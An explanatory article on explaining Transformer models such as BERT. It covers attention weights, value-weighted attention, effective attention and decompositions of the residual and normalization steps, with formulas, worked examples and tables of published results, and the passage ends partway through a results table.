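# Value-weighted attention and global encoding: explaining Transformers by what attention passes on

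## How a Transformer layer mixes tokens, and what an attention weight leaves out

Value-weighted attention measures how much each word of a text contributes to the computation of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. A Transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. In every layer, a component called attention blends information from other tokens into each token's vector, using weights between 0 and 1. The weight is only one factor in the computation. It multiplies a vector, and the layer then adds to the result, rescales it and transforms it. But the weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, and researchers have often treated them as an explanation, assuming that the token with the largest weight mattered most. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022)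 introduced GlobEnc, a method that accounts for nearly all of the steps in each layer and combines the layers into one score per input token.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the first Transformer, a machine translation model, and suggested that attention might also make models more interpretable. Much of the later work on explanation used BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and each of its tokens can attend to tokens on both sides. Its smaller version, BERT-base, represents each token by 768 numbers and has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute attention in parallel.

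### One token's path through a layer

Take the sentence "the film was not good" and follow the token "good". Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$ as it enters the layer, written as a row, and let $n$ be the number of tokens. In head $h$, three learned linear maps turn every vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q^h(x)=xW_Q^h+b_Q^h,\qquad k^h(x)=xW_K^h+b_K^h,\qquad v^h(x)=xW_V^h+b_V^h$$

The head takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with each token's key. A softmax then turns the $n$ results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

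$$\alpha^h_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q^h(x_i)\,k^h(x_j)^\top/\sqrt{d'}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp\left(q^h(x_i)\,k^h(x_l)^\top/\sqrt{d'}\right)}$$

The attention weight $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ is the share that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when it computes the output at token $i$. The query and key vectors have $d'$ dimensions, 64 in BERT-base. Without the division by $\sqrt{d'}$, the dot products would grow with $d'$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would make the softmax's gradients too small for training.

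If a head gives "not" a weight of 0.6 at the position of "good", then 0.6 times the value vector of "not" enters the sum for "good". The layer joins the sums from all heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Since both operations are linear, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), could write the output of attention as a plain sum over tokens, which extends to all heads:

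$$z_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha^h_{i,j}\,f^h(x_j),\qquad f^h(x)=v^h(x)\,W_O^h$$

Here $W_O^h$ is the slice of $W_O$ for head $h$. The vector $f^h(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector of token $j$, which is what the token supplies through that head before the attention weight scales it.

Next comes the residual connection, which adds the token's own incoming vector to the output of attention:

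$$z_i^+=z_i+x_i$$

Layer normalization (LayerNorm, or LN) then centres the vector, divides it by its standard deviation and rescales each dimension:

$$\tilde z_i=\mathrm{LN}_1(z_i^+),\qquad \mathrm{LN}(u)=\frac{u-m(u)}{s(u)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $m(u)$ and $s(u)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the components of $u$. Each normalization has its own learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\odot$ means multiplication component by component.

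The second half of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(u)=\phi(uW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The function $\phi$ is non-linear. In the original Transformer it replaces negative numbers with zero. BERT-base widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers at this point and then shrinks it back. A second residual connection and a second normalization complete the layer:

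$$\tilde z_i^+=\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde z_i)+\tilde z_i,\qquad \tilde x_i=\mathrm{LN}_2(\tilde z_i^+)$$

The vector $\tilde x_i$ is the input to the next layer. Only attention moves information from one token to another, but the other components affect how much of that information remains, because they change its size relative to what the token already had.

### Special tokens and the classifier

BERT adds special tokens to every text. The classification token, CLS, comes first, and the separator token, SEP, marks the end of a sentence or passage. Both have vectors and take part in attention like any other token.

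To classify a text, for instance as a positive or negative review, Devlin and colleagues attach a single new matrix $W$ to the final vector of CLS and compute

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\tilde x_{\mathrm{CLS}}\,W^\top\right)$$

with one probability in $p$ for each possible label. CLS is convenient for this because it has no word meaning to preserve and can collect information from the whole text. It does so usefully only after training. In BERT's first training phase the CLS vector served to predict whether one sentence really followed another, and Devlin and colleagues note that it is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until fine-tuning, the further training on the task at hand. For explanation, the arrangement narrows the problem. The classifier takes in nothing but the last CLS vector, so explaining its decision means finding out which input tokens shaped that vector.

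Models that generate text differ from BERT in two ways that matter for the formulas. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the prediction of the next word comes from the last token and not from the first. And most current language models normalize before each block instead of after it:

$$y_i=x_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha^h_{i,j}\,f^h(\mathrm{LN}_1(x_j)),\qquad \tilde x_i=y_i+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}_2(y_i))$$

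When normalization comes first, the attention weights also depend on the normalized vectors. Each block adds its output to the token's own vector without rescaling that vector. In BERT, normalization comes after the addition and rescales the old and new information together.

### What the weight leaves out

The attention weight looks like a small part of these formulas. It omits $f^h(x_j)$, whose length varies from token to token. It also omits the residual connection, which adds $x_i$ to the sum regardless of the attention weights, so a token whose attention weight on itself is near zero can still keep most of its old vector. The attention weight also leaves out both normalizations and the feed-forward network.

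Depth adds a further complication. BERT-base has 144 heads, so a text of 100 tokens produces 1.44 million attention weights, and somebody who wants one score per word has to combine the layers in some way. Nor does a weight in layer 8 refer to a word. It refers to a position, and by then the vector at that position is a blend of many words. Researchers therefore distinguish local attribution, which scores what tokens contribute to one another within a single layer, from global attribution, which scores what the input tokens contribute through the whole model. (Elsewhere in the literature on explanation, "local" often means an explanation of one prediction, and "global" one of the model's general behaviour.)

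### The dispute of 2019

Researchers questioned whether attention explains predictions before anyone had worked through this list for Transformers. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held reliably. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and the gradients of the output (how fast it changes when an input changes slightly) averaged 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that did not mix words before attention. Jain and Wallace also searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the real ones that changed the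 output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. For one negative review, the real weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Erasing the largest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, but in 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the class in their main model. They then erased weights in order of importance until the class changed, and compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradient. For every model that mixed words before attention, the texts where the gradient ranking changed the class sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

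Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped in weights that no trained model had produced, and argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They also showed that some of the datasets were poor test cases. On AG News, a model with its attention weights fixed as equal scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. They then managed to train whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, though the new weights differed less from the originals than those found by the text-by-text search. Finally, they used both sets of weights to guide a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights, so the learned weights did carry information about which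 words matter. On a medical dataset about anaemia, however, the original and imitators' weights did equally well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what kind of explanation one wants, which seems right. It is less clear how far the experiments apply to Transformers. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem came from the recurrent network, which spreads information between words before attention weights them. A Transformer does much the same in every layer, so there is some reason to expect the problem there too. However, Serrano and Smith left self-attention, the kind that Transformers use, for others to test.

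### Faithfulness and how to test it

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) clarifies the distinction at the center of the dispute, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with none. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because they would need to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample.

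One common yardstick is gradient-times-input saliency. Let $e_j$ be the vector of token $j$ at the very start of the model and $y_c$ the model's score for class $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{Saliency}_j=\left\|\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_j}\odot e_j\right\|_2$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each component of the vector, and multiplying by the component accounts for its size. The sum of these products would estimate how much the score would change if the vector shrank to zero, assuming the model is linear. The formula instead takes the length of the product vector, so it measures how strongly a token influences the score but not whether the token raises or lowers it. Saliency is an approximation, and agreement with it is indirect evidence of faithfulness.

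Masking tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defined the two most common ones. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text $x$, and $r$ the set of tokens that the explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p_c(x)-p_c(r)$$

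Suppose the model gives a review a probability of 0.95 of being negative. If deleting the top-ranked words lowers this to 0.60, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If those words alone yield 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Both depend on how many tokens one deletes, so DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, which gives the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC:

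$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus r_k)\right]$$

The set $r_k$ holds the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of tokens, $B$ is the set of these cut-offs, and $r_0$ is empty. AOPC for sufficiency is defined similarly.

The benchmark also showed that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On film reviews, attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked. But LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered texts, had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention weights.

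Masking treats the contributions of tokens as independent, so if two words carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, and both will look unimportant. It also produces text unlike the model's usual input. Many tests on BERT replace words with its mask token, which appears in pre-training but not in fine-tuning, so a drop in probability may partly reflect the unusual input rather than the missing word.

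With these caveats, masking tests give a rough idea of how attention weights fare on BERT itself. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), scored each token by the attention it receives from CLS, averaged over all layers and heads. A second version multiplied each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, keeping only positive gradients. For comparison they used random scores and SHAP, which estimates importance by running the model on many partly masked versions of the text. The average comprehensiveness was:

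| Score | SST-2 (film review sentences) | IMDB (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from CLS | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention from CLS times gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone beats chance on all three datasets but does much worse than the other two methods. The test somewhat favors SHAP because it evaluates scores by masking tokens, which is also how SHAP computes them. The gradient version doesn't have this advantage, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. Part of the information it adds to attention comes from the value vector, because the gradient with respect to $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ depends on $f^h(x_j)$, the vector that the weight multiplies.

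## Weighting attention by the value vectors

To measure directly what a token passes on, Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. They called the approach norm-based analysis, after the mathematical term for length. The product, value-weighted attention, leaves out the residual connection, the normalizations and the feed-forward network, but the decomposition behind it is exact within the attention step.

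### The output of a head as a sum

For a single head, the sum over tokens that Kobayashi and colleagues derived is

$$z_i^h=\sum_{j}\alpha^h_{i,j}\,f^h(x_j)$$

The softmax is non-linear, but it only determines the weights. Once they are fixed, everything that follows is linear, and each token has a term of its own. Since attention weights are positive, the length of a term is simply

$$\|\alpha^h_{i,j}\,f^h(x_j)\|=\alpha^h_{i,j}\,\|f^h(x_j)\|$$

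The layer also adds a fixed bias vector to the output of attention. Kobayashi and colleagues leave this vector out because it does not depend on any token. The bias inside the value vectors also adds the same constant to every output, because the attention weights sum to 1, but $f^h$ includes this bias, so it affects the lengths.

Suppose that a head computes the output for token C in a three-token text, with vectors of only three dimensions:

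| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Weighted vector | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (−0.25, 0, 0.25) | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) | 0.28 | 18% |
| B | 0.1 | (6, 0, −6) | (0.6, 0, −0.6) | 0.85 | 55% |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 3, −3) | (0, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.42 | 27% |

Token A receives 80 percent of the attention but accounts for 18 percent of the total length. Token B receives 10 percent of the attention and contributes three times as much length as A.

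The output is (0.4, 0.3, −0.7), the sum of the weighted vectors, and its length is 0.86. The three separate lengths add up to more than that, 1.56, because A's vector points directly opposite B's and cancels part of it. Lengths don't capture direction, a limitation that *Contribution Weights* (2026) addresses.

### Several heads

A layer has many heads, and there are two ways to combine their scores. One can add up the vectors that token $j$ supplies through all the heads and measure the result, or measure each vector and add up the lengths. The first number can never exceed the second:

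$$\Big\|\sum_{h}\alpha^h_{i,j}\,f^h(x_j)\Big\|\;\le\;\sum_{h}\big\|\alpha^h_{i,j}\,f^h(x_j)\big\|$$

The length of the sum can be much smaller than the sum of the lengths. If a second head passed (−0.6, 0, 0.6) from B to C, it would cancel B's vector from the first head. The length of the sum would be 0, and the sum of the lengths would be 1.70. The length of the sum is the better measure of what a token contributes to the layer's output, because the layer adds the heads' vectors together. The sum of the lengths shows how active the heads are, even where their vectors cancel.

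Kobayashi and colleagues used the length of the sum for their translation models, but averaged the lengths of individual heads when they plotted BERT's layers. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, also averaged over heads. They studied French speech recognition, where "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same and only a neighbouring word such as "les" reveals the plural. They used 1,000 recordings that the models had transcribed correctly, so the models should have drawn on the neighbouring word when processing the ambiguous one. In XLSR-53, value-weighted attention to this cue rose clearly in some of the middle layers, while raw attention was uniform and gave little information.

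### How much the lengths vary

Value-weighted attention differs from the attention weight only to the extent that a head's transformed value vectors differ in length. If they all had the same length, the two measures would rank tokens identically. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the lengths in all 144 heads of BERT-base, on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.22, so a typical length lay within about 22 percent of its head's mean. In the most variable head, however, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

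Most of this variation comes from the learned matrices. The vectors entering a layer have a coefficient of variation of only 0.12, probably because the previous layer has just normalized them. But the value and output matrices stretch some directions more than others, by a factor of at least 1.8 in each head that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled.

A variation of 22 percent is small compared with that of the attention weights, which range from almost 0 to almost 1. The correction probably matters most for tokens whose value vectors are much longer or shorter than average. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) supports this for newer models, where value vectors within a head had nearly equal lengths, except for the first token's.

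GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, looks less regular. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found that tokens with little attention could have very long value vectors. They point out that a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, twice as long as the one added by a token with all the attention and a value vector of length 1. They also trained a version of GPT-2 that rescaled every value vector to length 1, and it did almost as well in training as the ordinary version. The model evidently doesn't need the differences in length, although it uses them when the design allows.

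### Attention to separators as a "no-operation"

BERT's separator token, SEP, is the clearest case of a large weight on a short vector. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues collected Wikipedia passages for *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), and Kobayashi and colleagues later reused them. Each passage has two paragraphs, with a SEP token after each. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to these two tokens. Two tokens in 128 would receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

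Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to SEP serves as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot turn off its attention, and specialized heads attend to SEP when their function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 87 percent of the time, but for words that are not nouns it attends mostly to SEP. Clark and colleagues doubted another explanation, that SEP gathers information about its paragraph for other tokens to collect, because SEP directs more than 90 percent of its own attention to SEP tokens and so gathers little from the words.

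They supported the idea by showing that, from layer 5 onwards, the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to the attention on SEP was very small, so a small change in that attention would hardly have affected the predictions. This did not explain how a head could put most of its weight on a token and still take almost nothing from it.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that SEP's transformed value vectors are short, and tend to be shortest where the attention weights are largest. Across heads and passages, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. (An appendix describes the correlation as using the weighted length, but the main text and the table both give the plain length.) When they plotted value-weighted attention by layer, the peaks for SEP, CLS and punctuation mostly disappeared.

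The triangle inequality explains why this amounts to doing nothing, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on text generators of a different type, sets out:

$$\|z_i^h\|\le\sum_{j}\alpha^h_{i,j}\,\|f^h(x_j)\|$$

If most of the weight falls on short vectors, the head's output is also short, so adding it through the residual connection barely changes the token's vector.

The small gradients have much the same cause. Writing $L$ for the prediction error, the chain rule gives

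$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha^h_{i,j}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i^h}\,f^h(x_j)^\top$$

so a short $f^h(x_j)$ tends to produce a small gradient whatever the attention weight. The gradients and the lengths are therefore not fully independent pieces of evidence for the no-op reading. The behaviour of the specialized heads is separate support.

Current language models have similar attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first) that receive much attention but pass on little. According to *Contribution Weights*, a sink's vector also points against those of the other tokens. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the usual sinks from those with long value vectors, which can dominate the output.

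### Common words

SEP, CLS, the comma and the full stop are among the 50 most frequent tokens in BERT's training text, out of a vocabulary of about 30,000. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether BERT shortens the vectors of common tokens in general. They ranked tokens by frequency, with 1 for the most common, and averaged each token's scores over all heads. The rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of the transformed value vector, so rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors. Its correlation with the attention weight was only 0.06.

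The pattern remains when special tokens and punctuation are excluded. The correlation for length falls only slightly, to 0.69, while the one for the attention weight rises to 0.28. It makes sense that a model trained to guess hidden words would take little from words like "the", which appear nearly everywhere and so give little information about the hidden word. If so, a heat map of attention weights doesn't show most of the reduction in these words' influence, because BERT reduces it mainly through the value vectors.

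### A test on translation

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on word alignment, the task of finding which source word each translated word corresponds to. In a translation model, some of the attention takes its query from the translation so far and its keys and values from the source sentence, but the decomposition stays the same. They trained German-English models with six layers and four heads per layer. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score, then compared these choices with hand-marked alignments for 508 sentence pairs.

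At each step the model reads one English word and predicts the next, so the attention at that step could belong to either. When a model reads "a" and predicts "student", its early layers attend mostly to "ein" and its late layers to "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues tried aligning attention with each word. Using the input word has an advantage because the experiment feeds the model the reference translation, so the input word is always correct, while the model's prediction may not match the reference.

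The table gives the alignment error rate in percent, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better.

| Score and layer | Input word, 4 heads | Output word, 4 heads | Input word, 8 heads | Output word, 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Value-weighted attention, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 | 26.3 | 43.4 |
| Value-weighted attention, layer with the largest average length | 25.0 | 83.0 | 26.5 | 83.7 |

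Value-weighted attention does better than the attention weight in every comparison. With input words, it also beats fast_align, a conventional alignment program that scores 28.4, but not GIZA++, an older one that scores 21.0. The attention weights gave unstable results with input words, with a standard deviation across training runs of 3.7 points for four heads and 8.9 for eight, compared with 1.5 and 1.9 for value-weighted attention.

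Choosing the layer with the largest vectors (bottom row) is attractive because it requires no hand-marked data. Oddly, it finds a layer about as good as the best one for input words but a very poor one for output words. Individual heads show the same reversal. In one of the four-head models, heads whose vectors were longer on average tended to have lower error for input words (a rank correlation of −0.44) and higher error for output words (0.56).

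Kobayashi and colleagues did not explain this. A likely reason is that the largest vectors occur in an early layer. With four heads, the chosen layer has the same error for input words as layer 2, the best layer for input words. Early layers attend to the source of the word the model has just read, so matching such a layer with the next word puts most alignments one step off. If this is right, the lengths correctly show which layer takes most from the source sentence, but not which English word that information is for.

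### Where the improvement came from

Value-weighting improves on attention weights mainly because translation models put heavy attention on the token that marks the end of the source sentence. That token's transformed value vector is short, so value-weighting removes a frequent alignment error. The scoring increased the effect, because Kobayashi and colleagues counted a word aligned with the end token as having no alignment. Earlier studies had probably excluded that token from the start.

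Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, repeated the test with the attention on the end token and the final full stop set to zero. The error fell to 23.5 for input words and 39.3 for output words, both slightly lower than with value-weighted attention. On this task, value-weighted attention's advantage seems to come from discounting one or two tokens, and there is little sign that the lengths of ordinary words' vectors add anything.

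Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found that in each of five training runs, the model had shrunk the value vector of one of these tokens almost to zero, usually the end token but in one run the full stop. The model attended to these tokens when the English translation so far nearly determined the next word, as with "gentlemen" after "ladies and". For 49 percent of prepositions and similar words, which depend heavily on context, more than half of the attention went to the two tokens, compared with 4.5 percent of auxiliary verbs. Attending to a token with a near-zero value vector is the same no-op as in BERT, and here it lets the model keep the source sentence out of the calculation and rely on the translation so far.

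The choice of step also matters more than the weighting. Moving from output to input words lowered the error of plain attention weights by 18 points, while value-weighting lowered it by 5 or 6. Chen, Liu and colleagues reached an error of 20.9 from attention weights alone by choosing the right step and layer in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020). They trained their own models, so the figure is only roughly comparable with those in the table, but it is evidence that good alignments don't require value vectors.

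A more basic problem with using alignment to judge explanations is that it rewards agreement with human annotators, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, rather than faithfulness. If the model predicts "gentlemen" mainly from "ladies and", an explanation that points to the German word agrees with the annotators but misdescribes the prediction. The results for input words are even further from explaining a prediction, since they concern a word that the model has already read. The experiment does show that value-weighted attention recovers meaningful structure, but the evidence from BERT bears more directly on how attention works.

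### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) also used the value vectors to correct attention weights, but in a different way. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, they asked whether a head could produce the same output with different attention weights.

Stack the transformed value vectors of a text's $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $T$. If $a$ is the row of attention weights for one token, the head's output is $aT$. Every row of $T$ has passed through a value vector of 64 dimensions, so $T$ has a rank of at most 64. In a text of more than 64 tokens, some combinations of rows must therefore cancel out, which means that there are non-zero vectors $\tilde a$ with $\tilde aT=0$. These vectors form the left null space of $T$, and adding one of them to the weights changes nothing:

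$$(a+\tilde a)\,T=aT$$

Attention weights must also be positive and sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues showed that when a text has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights generally meet these conditions and give the same output. To construct them, they add to the original weights an $\tilde a$ whose entries sum to 0, scaled down so that every weight stays positive.

Effective attention is what remains after subtracting the part of the weights that lies in the null space. For the whole matrix $A$ of attention weights,

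$$A^{\perp}=A-\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(A)$$

In the three-token example, A's vector is B's divided by −24, so adding 24 units to A's weight and 1 unit to B's does not change the output. Removing the part of the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) that cancels out in this way leaves about (−0.003, 0.067, 0.100), which still produces the output (0.4, 0.3, −0.7). A's large weight disappears, as it should, but C now ranks above B, although B's weighted vector is twice as long as C's.

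The example illustrates an objection by Kobayashi and colleagues that effective attention accounts for whether weights cancel out, but not for the lengths of the vectors that the remaining weights multiply. In texts of up to 64 tokens, effective attention is also identical to ordinary attention because the null space is normally empty, while value-weighted attention differs from ordinary attention in texts of any length. Effective weights can be negative too, which makes them hard to read as shares.

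On BERT, effective attention and value-weighted attention partly agree. Brunner and colleagues found that the peak of attention on SEP in the middle layers vanished with effective attention. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks. They used a classifier to estimate how many attention maps had a vertical stripe, which appears when many tokens attend to the same one, usually a special token. With effective attention, the share fell from 27.9 to 5.1 percent on QNLI, a question-answering task, but only from 17.6 to 14.6 percent on the film review sentences of SST-2. In the last layer, SEP and punctuation lost most of their importance on nearly all tasks, but CLS did not. Kobayashi and colleagues had found small contributions from CLS too, but they had used BERT before fine-tuning, so the disagreement may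 not come from the methods. Sun and Marasović suggested comparing the two methods directly, and noted that value-weighted attention avoids the compute-intensive matrix decomposition that effective attention requires for every head.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) identified a gap in the proof. A head computes its weights from query and key vectors of limited size, so it cannot produce every set of positive weights that sums to 1. Brunner and colleagues had not checked whether a head could produce their alternative weights. With this restriction, the weights are closer to unique than the proof implied, although Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that they are still not fully unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's substitute weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues' objection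 weakens the claim about alternative weights but does not affect effective attention, because subtracting the null-space part preserves the output whether or not a head could have produced the resulting weights.

### Why not use gradients?

Gradients offer another route, and researchers had already used the size of the gradient between a token's input and the output of attention as a measure of contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that this repeats the mistake of relying on attention weights. In a simplified linear case, let the output be

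$$b=\sum_j k_j a_j,\qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial a_j}=k_j$$

The gradient with respect to $a_j$ is the coefficient $k_j$, which does not depend on the size of $a_j$. Attention has the same form, with the attention weight as the coefficient and the transformed value vector as the input. In the three-token example, the gradient with respect to A's transformed value vector is therefore 0.8, the attention weight, regardless of how short that vector is.

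Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that real attention is not linear in this way, since changing a token's vector also changes the attention weights. Their argument also applies only to the gradient on its own, not to gradient-times-input saliency, which restores the missing factor by multiplying the gradient by the vector.

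## Adding the residual connection and the first layer normalization

Value-weighted attention measures what each token adds to the output of attention, but not how much that output changes the token that receives it. BERT adds the output to the token's own vector and normalizes the sum, so the same output can change a short vector much more than a long one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended their norm-based analysis to both steps in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). By their measure, other tokens contribute on average less than a fifth of a token's new vector in BERT-base, whereas measuring by attention weights would attribute nearly all of it to them.

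### Splitting the normalization into a sum

The residual connection is easy to include because it is already an addition. Let $u_j$ be everything that token $j$ supplies to the vector of token $i$ before normalization:

$$u_j=\sum_h\alpha^h_{i,j}f^h(x_j)\ \text{ for } j\neq i,\qquad u_i=\sum_h\alpha^h_{i,i}f^h(x_i)+x_i$$

Token $i$ supplies two things, what it passes to itself through attention and its own old vector. Together the terms give $z_i^+=\sum_j u_j$.

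Normalization looks like an obstacle, because it divides by a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. The mean causes no such trouble: the mean of the components of a sum equals the sum of the means. Therefore

$$\mathrm{LN}_1(z_i^+)=\frac{\sum_j u_j-m\big(\sum_j u_j\big)}{s(z_i^+)}\odot\gamma+\beta=\sum_j\frac{u_j-m(u_j)}{s(z_i^+)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

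Each token now has its own term, which we can write as

$$g_i(u_j)=\frac{u_j-m(u_j)}{s(z_i^+)}\odot\gamma$$

Every term is divided by the same number, the standard deviation of the complete vector $z_i^+$. With this number fixed at the value the model computed, only linear operations remain, and the terms plus $\beta$ add up exactly to the vector that the model produced. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out $\beta$, which does not depend on the tokens.

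### The context-mixing ratio

To summarize the result in one number, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the terms from all other tokens and compare the length of that vector with the length of token $i$'s own term. The context-mixing ratio is

$$r_i=\frac{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i}g_i(u_j)\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i}g_i(u_j)\big\|+\big\|g_i(u_i)\big\|}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the token only kept its own information, and a ratio of 1 means that everything came from elsewhere.

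In the three-token example of the previous section, A and B together supplied (0.4, 0, −0.4) to token C, and C supplied (0, 0.3, −0.3) to itself. Suppose that C's own vector, as it entered the layer, was (1, 2, −3). The ratio then depends heavily on how much of the computation it covers:

| What the ratio includes | From A and B | From C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
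| Value-weighted attention | 0.57 | 0.42 | 57% |
| Attention weights and a fixed half residual | 0.45 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Value-weighted attention and the real residual | 0.57 | 4.14 | 12% |
| The same with normalization | 0.15 | 1.52 | 9% |

The 57 percent is lower than A and B's combined 73 percent in the earlier table because that table measured each vector separately. The ratio measures the sum of A's and B's vectors, which partly cancel each other.

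The fixed half residual comes from Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), which assumes that attention and the residual connection always matter equally. This assumption caps the ratio at 50 percent, but in the example it still overstates the mixing almost fourfold, because C's own vector is much longer than anything attention adds to it.

The last row assumes that normalization scales the first dimension by 0.2 and leaves the other two unchanged. Subtracting the mean has no effect here because the components of each vector already sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation scales both parts by the same factor, so it cannot change the ratio. The learned scale $\gamma$ does change it. The contributions from A and B lie in the first and third dimensions, while C's vector lies mostly in the second and third, so shrinking the first dimension reduces the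 contributions from A and B more.

In this example, the decomposition holds the standard deviation fixed at 2.64, its value with all three tokens. If A and B contributed nothing, the standard deviation would be 2.39, and C's own part would be about 10 percent longer than in the decomposition. The terms therefore describe how the actual vector is composed, but they do not predict what the model would produce without a token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) presents versions of GPT-2 that work without layer normalization and so do not have this problem.

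### How much BERT and RoBERTa mix

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for 32 models. These included BERT in several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained without the task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. The main data were the same 992 Wikipedia passages as before, now with about 12 percent of the tokens hidden behind BERT's mask token, as in its training. The average ratios, in percent, were:

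| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-tiny | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
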